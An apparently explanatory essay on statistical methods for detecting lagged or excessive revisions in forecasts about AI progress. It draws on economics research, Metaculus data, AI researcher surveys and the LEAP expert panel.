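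The average person made two forecasts per question, including the first, and moved 20 points at a time. People who made smaller changes were more accurate. The model predicted a score of 0.33 (lower is better) for an otherwise average forecaster who moved 10 points at a time and 0.39 for one who moved 31 points. Frequent revision helped by about the same amount. When Atanasov and colleagues divided people into four groups, those who made small, frequent revisions scored 0.292, and those who made large, infrequent ones scored 0.432. Re-entering an old number was associated with slightly worse scores, so rechecking a question without changing the forecast wasn't a sign of skill.

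People who revised their forecasts in small steps did better mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction. Frequent revisers had no advantage at the start, but they improved more over time. An hour of training, which included advice to start from historical base rates, made people's revisions 12% smaller on average. These smaller revisions accounted for about 29% of the training's effect on accuracy.

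Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated each forecaster's record with every revision up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while revisions 20% to 30% larger improved them by only 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones. This is evidence of conservatism, but correcting it would have made very little difference. Even people who made small revisions would have improved their scores by only 0.7%.

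These findings may not fully apply to AI. Most of the tournament's questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline, and it usually didn't. On those questions, small revisions were clearly associated with greater accuracy. On the rest, the relationship was about a third as strong and too weak to distinguish from zero. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in fields where large shifts are common, such as drug trials. Forecasts on some AI questions can also shift sharply, because one model release can settle them.

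### Telling the explanations apart

Smoothing makes revisions predictable from information that was available beforehand. The previous revision is the easiest predictor to test, but the forecaster's distance from the consensus and the news since their last revision may predict more. The size and frequency of revisions don't show whether a forecaster is holding something back. The best forecasters in the tournament made small, frequent revisions because their initial forecasts were good, while Bloomberg's forecasters made large, infrequent ones, and many of them had not yet fully accounted for old news.

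All of this evidence comes from economics, geopolitics and laboratory experiments. Reputation, herding, revision costs, inattention, offsetting and conservatism are plausible among AI forecasters, but researchers have not yet shown that any of them explains how AI forecasts change. Their importance probably varies with the source. People who publish a date for human-level AI under their own names have much more reason to defend it than survey respondents whose answers appear only in an average. Universities in the Bloomberg survey revised in 34% of months, compared with 47% for consultancies, and in Baley and Turen's model, universities had the highest revision costs and the weakest attachment to the consensus. If academic AI researchers behave similarly, outdated answers are a bigger problem in their forecasts than herding.

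An expert panel could easily test some of this by showing a random half of its members their previous answers and asking the other half to start afresh. If the members who saw their previous answers revised their forecasts less, then seeing those answers held them back. Developers could run the same comparison on AI forecasting systems, although the result might not apply to people.

| Cause | Expected trace | What would count against it |
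|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Moves continue in the same direction without fresh news | The forecaster moves just as slowly in private or anonymous forecasts |
| Fear of standing apart | Revisions close the gap to the published average | Hiding the average makes no difference |
| Cost of revising | Long gaps, then a jump that catches up with old news | Frequent small revisions |
| Inattention | Old numbers stay in place whatever happens | The forecaster revises related answers at the same time |
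| Fixed headline forecast | Near-term and later numbers move in opposite directions | The headline number moves whenever its parts do |
| Conservatism | Moves are too small and stop when the news stops | Larger moves would have made past forecasts less accurate |

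## How averages and changing panels distort a group's revisions

Reputation, inattention and conservatism can all make one person revise slowly. But most published forecasts about AI combine many people's answers, and averaging can also add a lag, as it did in the first section's example, where each member of the group revised in a single step.

The kind of average affects how that lag looks. Suppose ten forecasters each put 20% on an event, and then a report comes out that would move any of them to 60%. Each week, two more of them read it and immediately change their forecasts.

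| Week | Forecasters who have updated | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 28% | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 44% | 60% |
| 4 | 8 | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 10 | 60% | 60% |

The mean rises eight points a week for five weeks. The median doesn't move for the first two weeks, then jumps 40 points in the third, although only two people change their forecasts that week.

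A reader who can see the individual answers doesn't need to extrapolate, because by the end of the second week, the four people who have looked at the question since the report came out all say 60%.

Economists usually assume that chance decides who looks each week, so some of those who look have already read the report. If a fifth of the group looks each week, the mean closes a fifth of the remaining gap each time, giving 28%, 34%, 40% and 44%. This is the smoothing formula with a λ of 0.8, but here λ is the share of the group that doesn't look in a given week. Economists call this the sticky-information model.

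### Metaculus and the forecast that fell every day

The forecasting site Metaculus tries to limit this kind of lag by giving recent forecasts more weight in its headline figure, a median called the Community Prediction. Older forecasts still count until the forecasters change or withdraw them.

In *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained about one of these figures. The forecast that Kyiv would fall to Russian forces by April had dropped from 69% to 14% in two weeks, falling almost every day. If a share price fell this predictably, traders would bet on the next day's fall, which would make the price drop immediately. Alexander first suspected averaging. Perhaps many people had entered 80% at the start of the war, events had quickly shown that 10% was more accurate, and the average fell gradually as a couple of new people entered 10%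 each day. But a chart from Polymarket, where people bet real money, showed the same steady fall, and a market price isn't an average of old forecasts.

A reader pointed out another explanation, which Alexander added to his post. Some forecasts should fall every day that the predicted event doesn't happen. Someone who rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days has a 65% chance of rolling at least one zero. If no zero comes up, the chance falls to 61% after the first roll, 57% after the second, and 0% after the tenth.

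The approaching deadline accounts for part of the drop in the Kyiv forecast. The deadline was 32 days away on February 28 and 18 days away on March 14. If the city had been in equal danger every day, a forecast of 69% would have fallen to about 48% from the passage of time alone. The other 34 points of the drop must have come from news, from lag, or from a belief that the first days were the most dangerous.

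*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post written in response, looked for lag across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by checking whether a rise in the public median one day tended to come before another rise the next day. In general it came before a fall. The author attributes this to noise, since one odd forecast can move the median on a quiet question and the next few forecasts move it back. Questions with more forecasts showed less of this reversal, and the busiest ones seemed to have a small positive correlation, perhaps 0.1, which the author estimated by eye. For a question with many forecasters, a regression then estimated slight momentum at a gap of one day and a little reversal at two days.

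A correlation of 0.1 is of little practical use, because after a 10-point rise it implies a further rise of about one point. The author doubted that it would hold for any particular question and wasn't completely convinced that it existed.

The two-day result is stronger evidence than the one-day result because noise is less likely to hide a lag in it. Suppose a crowd's real belief typically changed by one point a day, and its published median closed only 5% of the gap to that belief each day. Random noise of just 0.16 points in the median would cancel the one-day correlation, but the two-day correlation would still be about 0.3. A lag that severe on the busiest questions should therefore have shown up in the two-day result, unless the noise lasted several days.

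One commenter asked whether the test should have used log-odds, a scale many forecasters prefer to think in. Another showed why it shouldn't. The forecaster in the first section, who was at 20% and waiting to move to either 50% or 10%, expected no change in her probability on average. On the log-odds scale, she starts at −1.39 and expects to end at −1.65 on average, so an analyst using that scale would find a drift in efficient forecasts.

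None of this settles much about AI. When Metaculus staff reviewed the site's record on AI, they found only 64 resolved yes-or-no questions. The site's best-known AI questions have dates as answers, and the test excluded questions of that kind. A question about the 2040s can also get little attention for weeks, so any lag could last months, and day-to-day changes would be the wrong way to look for it.

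Discarding old forecasts can reduce the lag in an average, but the remaining forecasts are fewer and noisier. Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, compared several ways of weighting forecasts on 650 Metaculus questions, which received an average of 893 forecasts over 145 days. They scored each method by its squared error, so lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A median of all the forecasts scored 0.143, as did a median of only the latest 20%. A median in which old forecasts steadily lost weight as new ones arrived did worse, at 0.151.

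Their own method, which estimates when the pattern of forecasts last changed and gives most weight to those made since then, scored 0.137. On a question asked in 2017 about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, it detected a probable change in early August and gave later forecasts three to four times the weight of earlier ones. The improvement is modest, which suggests that stale forecasts do limited harm on a typical question. They probably do more harm just after something important has happened, when people most want to know what the crowd thinks.

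### A correlation created by averaging over time

Averaging a series over a period can also make it look sluggish. Suppose a crowd's belief follows a random walk, so each day's change is unrelated to earlier ones, and a website publishes the average for each month. A jump on January 25 raises the belief for only the last week of January but for all of February. Part of the jump therefore appears in January's change and the rest in February's, so the two changes tend to have the same sign.

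The simplest case has two readings in each period. Call the readings x₁ to x₆, and call the unpredictable steps between them e₂ to e₆, so that x₂ = x₁ + e₂ and so on. The first two changes in the average are

(x₃ + x₄)/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = (e₂ + 2e₃ + e₄)/2

(x₅ + x₆)/2 − (x₃ + x₄)/2 = (e₄ + 2e₅ + e₆)/2.

Both contain e₄. If each step has a variance of 1, the two changes have a covariance of 1/4 and each has a variance of 6/4, which makes their correlation 1/6. With n readings in each period, the correlation is

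(n² − 1) / (4n² + 2),

and this approaches 0.25 as n grows. The economist Holbrook Working published the result in 1960.

An analyst who mistook 0.25 for a smoothing coefficient would expect a nine-point rise to continue for another three points. The next monthly average will probably be a little higher, but the crowd's belief is not still rising, because the latest daily reading already includes the full rise. An analyst can avoid this mistake by using end-of-month readings instead of monthly averages.

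Averaging over overlapping periods makes the effect much larger. If the website published a new average of the previous 30 days each day, consecutive changes would share 29 of their 30 daily steps, and the correlation between them would be 0.97. The correlation of about 0.1 on busy Metaculus questions therefore suggests that the site's median doesn't behave like a long moving average.

Expert surveys have much less of this problem, because each one collects answers over a few weeks and the next comes months or years later. News can still arrive while a survey is open. METR added the Mythos preview to its chart three days before LEAP's spring 2026 survey closed. Many panelists must therefore have answered without seeing it.

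### Comparing the consensus with the outcome

When outcomes are available, economists can measure how far a group's forecast falls short. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, related the error in a group's mean forecast to the group's last revision:

outcome − mean forecast = c + β × (mean forecast − previous mean forecast) + error.

If β is positive, the group's last revision tended to go in the right direction but not far enough. In the sticky-information model, β equals λ / (1 − λ). The movement still to come is the same multiple of the last revision, because the unpublished part of the revision is also the predictable part of the error.

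For US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, they found a β of 1.23 (standard error 0.50), which implies a λ of 1.23 / 2.23, or 0.55. The survey was quarterly, so the average forecaster would take in new information every 1 / (1 − 0.55) = 2.2 quarters, or six to seven months.

Two standard errors either side of 1.23 gives a range from 0.23 to 2.23, so the expected further movement after a one-point rise in the mean forecast is anywhere from about a quarter of a point to more than two points. The range is this wide even with four decades of quarterly surveys, and no AI forecast has a record nearly as long.

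The correction also improves accuracy less than the size of β might suggest, because most forecast error comes from events nobody had foreseen. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a study by Crowe, which found that adjusting consensus forecasts for their last revision would have cut mean squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

The regression can't show why the group is slow. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that a reputational penalty for revising, like the one in the previous section, leads to the same equation. They doubt that reputation is the main cause, because they found similar results for academics, banks, other businesses and consumers, and for expectations inferred from financial markets. Their argument is reasonable, since consumers have no clients to reassure, but it doesn't rule out some reputational smoothing among the professionals.

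### Individuals who over-react in a group that under-reacts

A consensus can also lag when everyone pays close attention, if each person's evidence is noisy. Suppose two forecasters are estimating how long a task an AI system will be able to complete by December. Both start at 2 hours, and the right answer will turn out to be 4. The first then sees evidence that suggests 6 hours, and the second sees evidence that suggests 2. If this evidence is about as unreliable as their starting estimate, each should move halfway towards it. The first moves to 4 hours and the second stays at 2, so their mean is 3, an hour too low, although both handled their evidence correctly. Averaging the two pieces of evidence would cancel their errors and give 4 hours, but the mean forecast moves only halfway there because each forecaster moved only halfway towards their own evidence.

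If they trust their evidence too much and go 70% of the way, the first forecaster moves to 4.8 hours and overshoots. The second stays at 2, so the mean is 3.4, which is still too low. The group has under-reacted even though the forecaster who revised over-reacted.

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2020) reports this combination in real forecasts. It applies Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression to individual forecasters as well as to the consensus. Individuals who raised their forecasts typically ended up too high, while the consensus typically ended up too low after a rise. A slow-moving panel average is therefore poor evidence that the panel's members are too cautious. In the two-person example, persuading the forecasters to revise less would make the first one more accurate and the average less accurate.

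Economists disagree about how individual forecasters err. Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, found that individuals stay too close to their old forecasts when news arrives, in every survey he studied and at every horizon. He rejects both the sticky-information model and the noisy-evidence model as explanations of individual behavior. Dovern and colleagues also found positive slopes for individuals, but smaller ones than for averages in 29 of 31 countries. Averaging therefore usually makes the group look more sluggish than its members, whichever way individuals err.

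The size of the lag probably varies over time too. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* argues that the relation between errors and revisions has changed over the years. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that the lag in US forecasts shrank during the turbulent 1970s, reached its lowest point around 1983, and then grew as the economy calmed. They also found no important lag in forecasts made shortly after September 11, 2001, and less lag after a few quarters of recession. Dovern and colleagues, however, say that revisions to average forecasts become more predictable in recessions. If people catch up faster when events are dramatic, the λ of about 0.5 from economic surveys may be too high for AI forecasts in 2026.

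That number also calls for caution because Coibion and Gorodnichenko studied forecasts up to a year ahead, where they think people disagree mainly because they have different information. For longer horizons, they expect differences between people's models to matter more. Two panellists who disagree about AI's effect on society by 2040 have probably seen the same product launches and drawn different conclusions. Their average will move when some of them change how they think about the question, and a model of news spreading through a group is of little use for estimating how long that takes.

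### Surveys that ask different people each time

A group's forecast can change without any member revising. Metaculus gives an example in its user guide. On the first day, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day at 20%, which lowers the prediction to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, which lowers it to 50%, 20 points below where it started.

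This problem is worse in the best-known surveys of AI researchers, because each round draws a new sample. The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, gave machines a 50% chance of matching or beating people at all or nearly all tasks.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | 20% | 2060 |
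| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the 2019 survey, which, like the 2016 survey, went to people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. By 2023, the AI Impacts survey covered six publication venues and had nearly four times as many respondents as the year before. The date also moved most that year, by 12 years. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, so a good part of the shift was probably a real change of opinion, but some of it may reflect differences between the two groups of respondents.

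Who answers a survey can greatly affect its average forecast. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI about 49% sooner than those who had studied in North America. Suppose the North American group expects to wait 40 years and the Asian group about 20. If the Asian group grows from 20% to 40% of the sample, the average wait falls from 36 years to 32 even though nobody has revised their forecast.

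Response rates have halved since 2016, which gives more room for such effects. In 2019, respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and they scored lower on a common measure of publication record. Zhang and colleagues did not consider the overall bias worrying, but drawing the same conclusion at a response rate of 10% would require new evidence.

The wording of the question also changed. The main 2019 survey asked when machines would collectively outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The date hardly differed from the one in the AI Impacts surveys, although one would expect it to be earlier because the AI Impacts standard covers every task and is harder to meet. Either the respondents paid little attention to the definition, or some other difference between the surveys offset the effect of the easier standard.

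The wording of the question also changed the answers. Some people in the 2019 survey gave the number of years until human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's timelines were 57% shorter. A survey team can hold this effect constant by splitting every sample between the two wordings in the same proportions, but a reader who compares surveys by different teams has to check how each one asked the question.

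The way analysts combine the answers also changes the forecast date. Each respondent supplies three points, and the analysts fit a smooth curve through them that gives a probability for every year. In 2016, the survey team averaged the respondents' probabilities year by year and got 2061. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of the numbers that define each curve's shape, which gave 2058 for the same 2016 answers. This three-year gap is bigger than the apparent change in opinion between 2016 and 2022. The type of curve they used also assumes that the event will happen eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks human-level AI may never arrive.

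Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026. Their forecast of human-level AI by 2042 therefore predated every AI model released in 2025 and 2026.

### What Zhang and colleagues could say about stability

Zhang and colleagues first compared their 2019 sample with the 2016 sample, using the same calculation for both. The forecast date moved from 2058 to 2060, a difference that was not statistically significant. They describe this as stability in how researchers think about the question.

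The team also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. As far as the team knew, nobody had gone back to the same respondents for an AI forecast before. Of the 352, 84 replied, and 49 gave answers that the team could match to their earlier ones. The combined date for these 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57.

The 14-year shift was not statistically significant, so it shows neither that researchers had become more sceptical nor that their views had stayed the same. Because AI researchers disagree so widely, a survey of 49 of them could easily have missed a change of ten years in either direction. The stable date in the larger samples doesn't settle the matter, because an average can stay the same while many people move in opposite directions.

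The people who replied again may not have been typical either. Only 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply, so the matched group had a smaller share of people from a background that tends to expect AI sooner. This can't create a false revision, because each person's new forecast is compared with their own earlier one, but it limits how far the result applies to people outside the group.

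The expected date for human-level AI barely moved between 2016 and 2019, while the dates for nearer milestones changed much more. In 2016, respondents gave an AI an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2059. In 2019, the date was 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain the difference. Respondents may have kept the date for human-level AI about the same because they thought writing a bestseller had little to do with the hardest tasks, or because they never worked out what one answer implied for the other.

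### LEAP and the same people asked twice

LEAP is designed to survey the same people repeatedly, with monthly surveys planned until 2028. It began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most rounds introduce new questions, and the eighth, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question.

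The repeated question was about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panellists divide 100% probability among the levels of the scale, and the institute uses this to calculate an expected level. Someone who puts 50% on level 7 and 50% on level 9 has an expected level of 8, the same as someone who is certain of level 8.

The mean expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute also reports a rise of 0.07 for the public. Because the same people answered both times, a change in membership can't explain these rises. However, the panel started with at least 360 experts and superforecasters, and only 264 answered both times. If those who dropped out were mostly sceptics, the full panel may have moved less.

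The answers about the single most likely level shifted more visibly. The share of experts who chose level 8, a "technology of the century" like electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026. A small change in someone's probabilities can change which level they rate most likely, so these figures probably exaggerate how much opinion moved.

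About 74% of individuals finished within one point of their first answer. Roughly 40 people (15%) rose by more than one point, and 29 (11%) fell by more than one point. If each of these 69 people had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five. These larger changes alone therefore provide little evidence of a shared upward shift, and a proper test would also have to include the many smaller changes.

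The 29 people who lowered their estimates by more than a point saw the same nine months of AI progress as everyone else. Some may have had good reasons, while others may have forgotten what they said in 2025 and given a slightly different answer. With only two answers from each person, an analyst can't separate a change of mind from noise.

A third answer from each person would let an analyst regress second revisions on first revisions across all 264 people. News that moved everyone equally would go into the regression's constant, and the slope would show whether people who raised their answers more than average in the first period did so again in the second. With that many people, the standard error would be about 0.06, compared with 0.45 for five revisions of a single forecast. The slope would be close to −0.5 if the changes between 2025 and 2026 were mostly noise, and positive if people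 had been holding back part of a real change.

Even that regression would not show whether the whole panel was late. If every member had reported only half of the same change in belief, their forecasts would all rise together in the next round, and the rise would look like shared news in the regression. An analyst would need many rounds or a known outcome to detect a shared lag, and this question won't resolve until 2040.

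Repeating a question can also mislead if the answer depends on who is on the panel. LEAP once asked its members what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most closely resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert said 23%. This answer forecasts a vote share and doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario and someone who is 99% sure would both answer 30%. If the panel later recruited more people from AI companies, a member could sensibly raise her answer because she expected the new members to vote differently, without changing her view of AI.

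The later rounds have added little to the record of revisions. The ninth covered the risks of AI, and the tenth, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, covered its possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises the tenth round and reports no repeated questions. If the institute keeps the same nine-month gap, panel members will next answer the question about 2040 in early 2027, and each will then have two revisions to compare.

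## Testing whether probabilities move as much as they should

Nordhaus's regression gives the same slope whether a forecaster's revisions are about ten points each or a tenth of a point, because it compares revisions only with one another. But probabilities have a fixed scale from 0% to 100%, so an analyst can also ask whether a forecaster changed her mind too much or too little for what she learned. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) built a test on this idea in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. The analyst can run it without knowing what news the forecaster received or how the question turned out.

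### Belief movement and uncertainty reduction

Belief movement is the sum of squared changes in a probability over a period. A rise from 20% to 50%, for example, adds 0.3² = 0.09. The uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in uncertainty from the start to the end of the period, and it is negative if the forecaster ends up less sure than she began. Augenblick and Rabin showed that a forecaster who updates correctly should expect belief movement to equal uncertainty reduction.

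The forecaster in the first section was at 20%, with a 25% chance of moving to 50% and a 75% chance of moving to 10%. Her expected movement is

0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03.

Her uncertainty today is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. It will be 0.25 if she moves to 50% and 0.09 if she moves to 10%, so its expected value is 0.13. The expected reduction in her uncertainty is therefore also 0.03.

The general proof takes a few lines. Call today's probability p₁ and the next one p₂. For a single revision,

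movement − uncertainty reduction
= (p₂ − p₁)² − [p₁(1 − p₁) − p₂(1 − p₂)]
= (2p₁ − 1)(p₁ − p₂).

She already knows p₁, and by the martingale property the average of her possible values of p₂ is p₁. The last bracket therefore averages zero, and so does the whole expression. Adding up several revisions extends this result to any period, so the test also works on questions about 2040. If the analyst follows a question until its answer is known, the final uncertainty is zero, and expected movement equals the initial uncertainty.

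### Why one quiet path proves nothing

Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and end at 100%, each reducing her uncertainty by 0.25. The first makes one jump, so her movement is 0.5² = 0.25, equal to the reduction in uncertainty. The second takes five steps of 10 points, so her movement is only 5 × 0.1² = 0.05.

The second forecaster seems to have held back. Splitting a jump into five equal parts cuts its movement to a fifth, so smoothing would produce this record. But she may instead have expected either a 10-point rise or a collapse to zero each month. If so, the martingale property requires her to give the rise a probability of 5/6 when her forecast is 50%, 6/7 when it is 60%, and so on. Her full set of possible histories would then look like this.

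| What happens | Chance | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Five rises, ending at 100% | 50.0% | 0.05 |
| Collapse from 50% | 16.7% | 0.25 |
| Collapse from 60% | 11.9% | 0.37 |
| Collapse from 70% | 8.9% | 0.51 |
| Collapse from 80% | 6.9% | 0.67 |
| Collapse from 90% | 5.6% | 0.85 |
| Average | | 0.25 |

Half the time, her probability rises to 100% in small steps, and she has made no mistake. The large movements in the other half raise the average across all cases to 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin use a similar example, in which a politician wins unless he makes a gaffe, to prove that too little movement along a single path is never grounds for suspicion.

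However, a single path can have too much movement. If a question starts at 50%, a correct forecaster provably has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, which would take more than eight swings of 50 points.

Detecting too little movement takes many questions. If 200 independent questions all started at 50%, their combined movement should average 50, and it would fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. If all 200 climbed quietly to 100%, their combined movement would be only 10, which is too low to attribute to chance. These limits are very conservative. In practice, Augenblick and Rabin average the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction over all revisions and test whether that average differs significantly from zero. As a rule of thumb, they recommend data with a total movement of at least 3. For questions followed until they resolve, an analyst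 can instead check that the starting uncertainties add up to at least 3, which takes 12 questions starting at 50% or 19 starting at 20%.

The analyst also has to include questions whose answer was no. In the table, the histories that end at 100% have a movement of 0.05, and the rest average 0.45. A study of only the AI milestones that were reached would therefore make even a perfect forecaster seem to update too little.

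### What the test detects

The formula (2p₁ − 1)(p₁ − p₂) is positive when a forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. The test therefore checks whether forecasts drift towards 50% on average, which makes its sign easy to misread. The series from the first section, 20%, 24%, 28%, 32%, 36%, 40%, has a movement of only 0.008, but uncertainty rose by 0.08, so the test counts it as excess movement. It would do this even if the forecaster had believed 40% from the start and reported it only gradually.

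Smoothing shows up as too little movement only when the sample includes news in both directions and follows the forecasts long enough afterward. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% on each question, learns the answer, and publishes half the change now and half later. A fifth of the time she goes to 60% and then 100%, and otherwise she goes to 10% and then 0%. Her movement, the sum of her squared changes, averages 0.08, half of the 0.16 it should be.

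The test can miss inattention. A forecaster who ignores the news for six months and then catches up fully in one step has the same expected movement as one who revised throughout. The Bloomberg forecasters who revised rarely might therefore pass both this test and the slope test. For the same reason, the test also works with unevenly spaced surveys.

The test also cannot detect a single unwarranted revision from exactly 50%, because 2p₁ − 1 is zero there and every revision from that point balances.

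Augenblick and Rabin compared their test with tests of whether one revision predicts the next. They simulated a forecaster who gives each piece of evidence 85% of its proper weight, a milder error than that of the conservative chip-counter, who gave it half. With 100 questions, their test detected the error 63% of the time, and the best of the other tests detected it 14% of the time. With 30 questions, the rates were 25% and 8%. These simulations cover people who misjudge evidence. The slope test is better suited to detecting people who deliberately publish their revisions in instalments.

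### Noise in the reported numbers

Random errors in the answers add movement that has nothing to do with belief. Suppose each report equals the forecaster's belief plus a fresh error with a standard deviation of σ. The reported change is then

true change + new error − old error.

The two errors add 2σ² to the expected squared change. They add nothing to the expected uncertainty reduction if the noise is equally large at the start and the end, because it lowers measured uncertainty by σ² at both. The correction is therefore

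corrected movement = reported movement − 2σ² × number of revisions.

Noise of 5 percentage points adds 0.005 to measured movement per revision. Suppose that, over four revisions, a group's beliefs move by 0.04 on average while their uncertainty falls by 0.06, so their beliefs move a third less than they should. The noise adds 0.02, which raises reported movement to 0.06. This matches the fall in uncertainty, so the data no longer show the under-reaction.

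The analyst still has to find σ. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from the reports. An error that raises one revision lowers the next, so if true changes are unrelated to each other, the product of two successive revisions averages −σ². Multiplying this by −2 gives the amount to subtract per revision. The method was checked on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent with noisy reports. The agent's excess movement was 0.024 per step before the correction, close to the predicted 0.025, and indistinguishable from zero afterwards.

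This method works less well on a forecaster who smooths, because her true revisions tend to have the same sign. This offsets some of the reversal that noise causes, so the analyst subtracts too little and may miss the smoothing. A survey team could avoid the problem by asking the same people the same question twice within a few days, before any news arrives. If they don't remember their first answers, the average squared difference between the two answers is 2σ², which is the amount to subtract.

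### What the test has found

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to people, a computer model and a betting market. They report the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction, which should be 1.

| Forecasts | Size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical forecasters, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs baseball model, 2006–2010 | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Betfair sports market, 2006–2014 | 286,257 events | 1.05 |

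The geopolitical forecasts come from the Good Judgment Project, whose members Atanasov and colleagues also studied. These forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. The habit was fairly stable. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Noise could explain the result only if it had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points in reports near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Their judgement is fair for average noise, but some forecasters may have been careless, because they were paid for taking part and not for accuracy.

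Atanasov and colleagues seemed to find the opposite, because most of the forecasters they studied would have been slightly more accurate with larger revisions. The two findings may be compatible. A forecaster who starts at 90% when the evidence supports 60%, and then comes down to 70%, shows excess movement because she has moved towards 50%. Her main mistake was starting too high, but she would also have been more accurate if she had come down further.

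The ratio alone doesn't show which error a forecaster is making. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a forecaster who gives new evidence 15% too much weight has a ratio of 1.16, and one who weighs new evidence correctly but discounts her previous belief by 5% each time has a ratio of 1.14. Slightly discounting earlier beliefs can therefore produce a lot of excess movement, and a project might reduce it by having forecasters write down their earlier reasons.

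The baseball model estimates a team's chance of winning from how often teams won from similar positions over roughly the previous ten years. Its ratio may be low because the game had changed. If a lead that used to win 90% of games now wins all of them, the model will underestimate the leading team's chances until the game ends. AI forecasts based on historical rates of progress could have the same fault if progress has sped up. The market's small excess came largely from tiny trades, and the ratio fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin removed them.

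### Weak evidence and strong evidence

An overall ratio near 1 can hide two errors that cancel. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2023) found that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In the simplest part of the experiment, 500 people started at 50% and received one clue that was correct with a stated probability. The clues came in 16 strengths. When the clue was less than 60% reliable, people moved too far, and they treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were. Between 60% and two-thirds, there was little clear error. Above that, people didn't move far enough.

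Measured in log-odds, the pattern fits the formula

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76,

and the switch from over-reaction to under-reaction comes at a reliability of 64%. Earlier experiments had mostly found under-reaction, probably because nearly all of them used clues stronger than this.

The formula gives a rough prediction for AI forecasts. Suppose ten minor model releases each provide enough evidence to move a forecaster from 50% to 51%. Together they should take her to 60%, but if she judges each one separately and over-reacts as people did in the experiment, she will reach 68%. One large surprise that should take her from 50% to 90% will take her only to 83%. Forecasters may therefore revise too much over a series of minor releases and too little after a startling result.

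The prediction depends on how people receive the news. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people who see several clues give too little weight to how many there are. A crowd forecaster who reacts to each release might therefore revise too much, while a panellist who looks back over nine months of releases might revise too little. Participants also made smaller errors as they gained experience in the experiment, so practised forecasters may be less affected. The researchers told participants how reliable each clue was, whereas AI forecasters have to judge for themselves how much a model release should change their forecasts for 2040.

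Markets showed the same pattern with real money at stake. Augenblick and colleagues assumed that news is usually weaker when the outcome is further away, and compared movement with uncertainty reduction at different times before the outcome. In prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction until about two weeks before the options expired, then matched it or fell below it. Sports betting showed a similar pattern. Option prices are an imperfect record of belief because they also reflect attitudes to risk, but this is less of a problem with bets on a game. If the pattern extends to questions decades away, monthly changes in AI forecasts are more likely to be too large than too small.

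### Predicting the update from the current forecast

A related test asks whether the current forecast predicts the next change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit the line

update = a + M × current forecast + error

across many questions. M should be zero. If it is positive, high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If it is negative, forecasts tend to come back towards the middle. When the average update is zero, this is nearly the same test as Augenblick and Rabin's, because the average excess movement per revision equals −2 × M × the variance of the current forecasts.

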